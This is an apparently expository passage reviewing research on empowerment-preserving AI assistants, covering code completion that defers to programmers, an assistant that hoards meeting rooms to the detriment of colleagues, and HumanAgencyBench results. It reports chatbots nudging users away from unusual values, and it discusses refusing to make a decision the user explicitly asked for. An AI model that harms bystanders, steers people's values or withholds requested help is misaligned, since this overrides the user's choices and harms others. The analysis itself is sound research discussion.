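Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people do on average at reaching their goals. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. Real users favor some goals over others, like the person who wants A nine times in ten, so the proof gives little assurance about any particular user. They did not test their method with real people. The method also requires observing the person's actions, which can be difficult outside a game.

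### Stopping at the programmer's decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to language models that suggest code. When the next piece of a program is predictable, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant might as well do it. When several continuations are plausible, the assistant should stop and let the programmer choose. They trained it on the longest continuation of each program whose total probability, according to a language model, stayed above a threshold:

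$$P(\text{continuation}) > 2^{-\eta}$$

With η at 0.32, the setting in their main simulations, the threshold is 80%. In the earlier example of a sceptic typing "I think the new policy is", the software gave "a good idea" a probability of only 57.5%, so an assistant that followed this rule exactly would stop before the opinion, as one would hope. But it would still finish "I want my" with "coat" for the person who wanted a goat, because the language model was almost certain. The rule is better at protecting choices on which people commonly differ than at protecting one person's unusual choice.

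Eighteen programmers then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary model limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
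| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Ellis and colleagues go too far in concluding that their assistant completes the obvious and no more. This study used η = 4, which allows continuations with a total probability as low as about 6%, so the assistant could make three 50/50 choices in a row for the programmer. Programmers may also have deleted fewer characters with the new assistant just because its suggestions were shorter. If accepted suggestions were of average length, programmers deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from the new assistant and 16% from the ordinary one.

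It is still encouraging that people preferred an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less at a time. But the study didn't measure how much control they felt, or test whether their programs would have differed more if they had wanted different things. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, where the goal is fixed in advance, while a programmer designing a new product has many more decisions that an assistant could take over.

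### Which options, and whose

The hovering copilot illustrates a general problem, which is that people often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child have fewer choices of holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having one for that reason. Signing a lease or finishing an essay also closes off alternatives. Effective empowerment helps a little, because it counts only influence that people use. But it still treats all differences between outcomes as equally important, so a thousand ways to phrase an apology could count for more than the choice of whether to apologise.

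A designer could weight the outcomes by how much the user values them, but that requires inferring what the user values, which these methods were meant to avoid. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that an assistant infers the goal when there are few candidates and the evidence is good, and otherwise keeps the user's options open. This seems sensible for a robot moving blocks, though the assistant must still be able to detect when its inference is unreliable.

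More control for the user can mean less for someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for colleagues to arrange their own work. To measure such losses, the paper compares a bystander's empowerment under the assistant with their empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. In simulated grids with movable boxes, assistants trained to help one user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the conditions. A more capable assistant didn't always do more damage.

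Their measure also detects a loss that a list of available outcomes would not show. A room may still be free at times, but if the assistant decides when, the colleague has no influence over its availability. The simulated people in these experiments did not change their behaviour in response, but real colleagues would probably complain or start booking rooms earlier.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that standard empowerment ignores people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, and how to combine the interests of several people. It proposes a single objective that accounts for all three, and behaviour such as accepting human correction is supposed to follow from that objective without separate rules. Accounting for limited rationality would matter for the reversed mouse, since an option a person can't work out how to use gives them little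 control in practice.

### Scoring chatbots on support for agency

Nobody can list all the states that a conversation might lead to, so researchers who study chatbots have scored their behaviour instead. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated user messages for each. One language model wrote the messages, and another scored every reply by deducting points from ten. These are the average scores as percentages:

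| Behaviour | What the chatbot should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value instead of steering the user toward a conventional one | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
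| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

The last behaviour is the most relevant to intent inference, and it improved quickly. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest, all from 2025, scored between 62% and 81%. Progress on the other behaviours was less steady. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

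The test of value manipulation comes closest to measuring success on an unlikely goal. The simulated user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but scored lowest of any developer's on this test, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. A model that is good at declining to make people's decisions for them may still push them toward what most people would want.

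Some of the other behaviours can conflict with doing what the user asks. In the tests of important decisions, the user explicitly asks the chatbot to decide and gives reasons, such as stress. A chatbot that refuses leaves the decision with the user but denies them the help they chose. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what supports agency, and they advise against trying to maximise the scores. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, they agreed little with one another (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scoring model agreed better with their average rating (0.58), but an average of conflicting opinions isn't necessarily the right standard.

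Each test is also a single message and reply, so it can't show whether a user gradually hands over more decisions. Sharma and colleagues recommend following people across several sessions and interviewing them about how much power they feel they have. They also suggest that assistants check in with users periodically. If someone has spent weeks sending romantic messages that a chatbot wrote, it might help for the chatbot to ask what they would like to say before offering the next draft.
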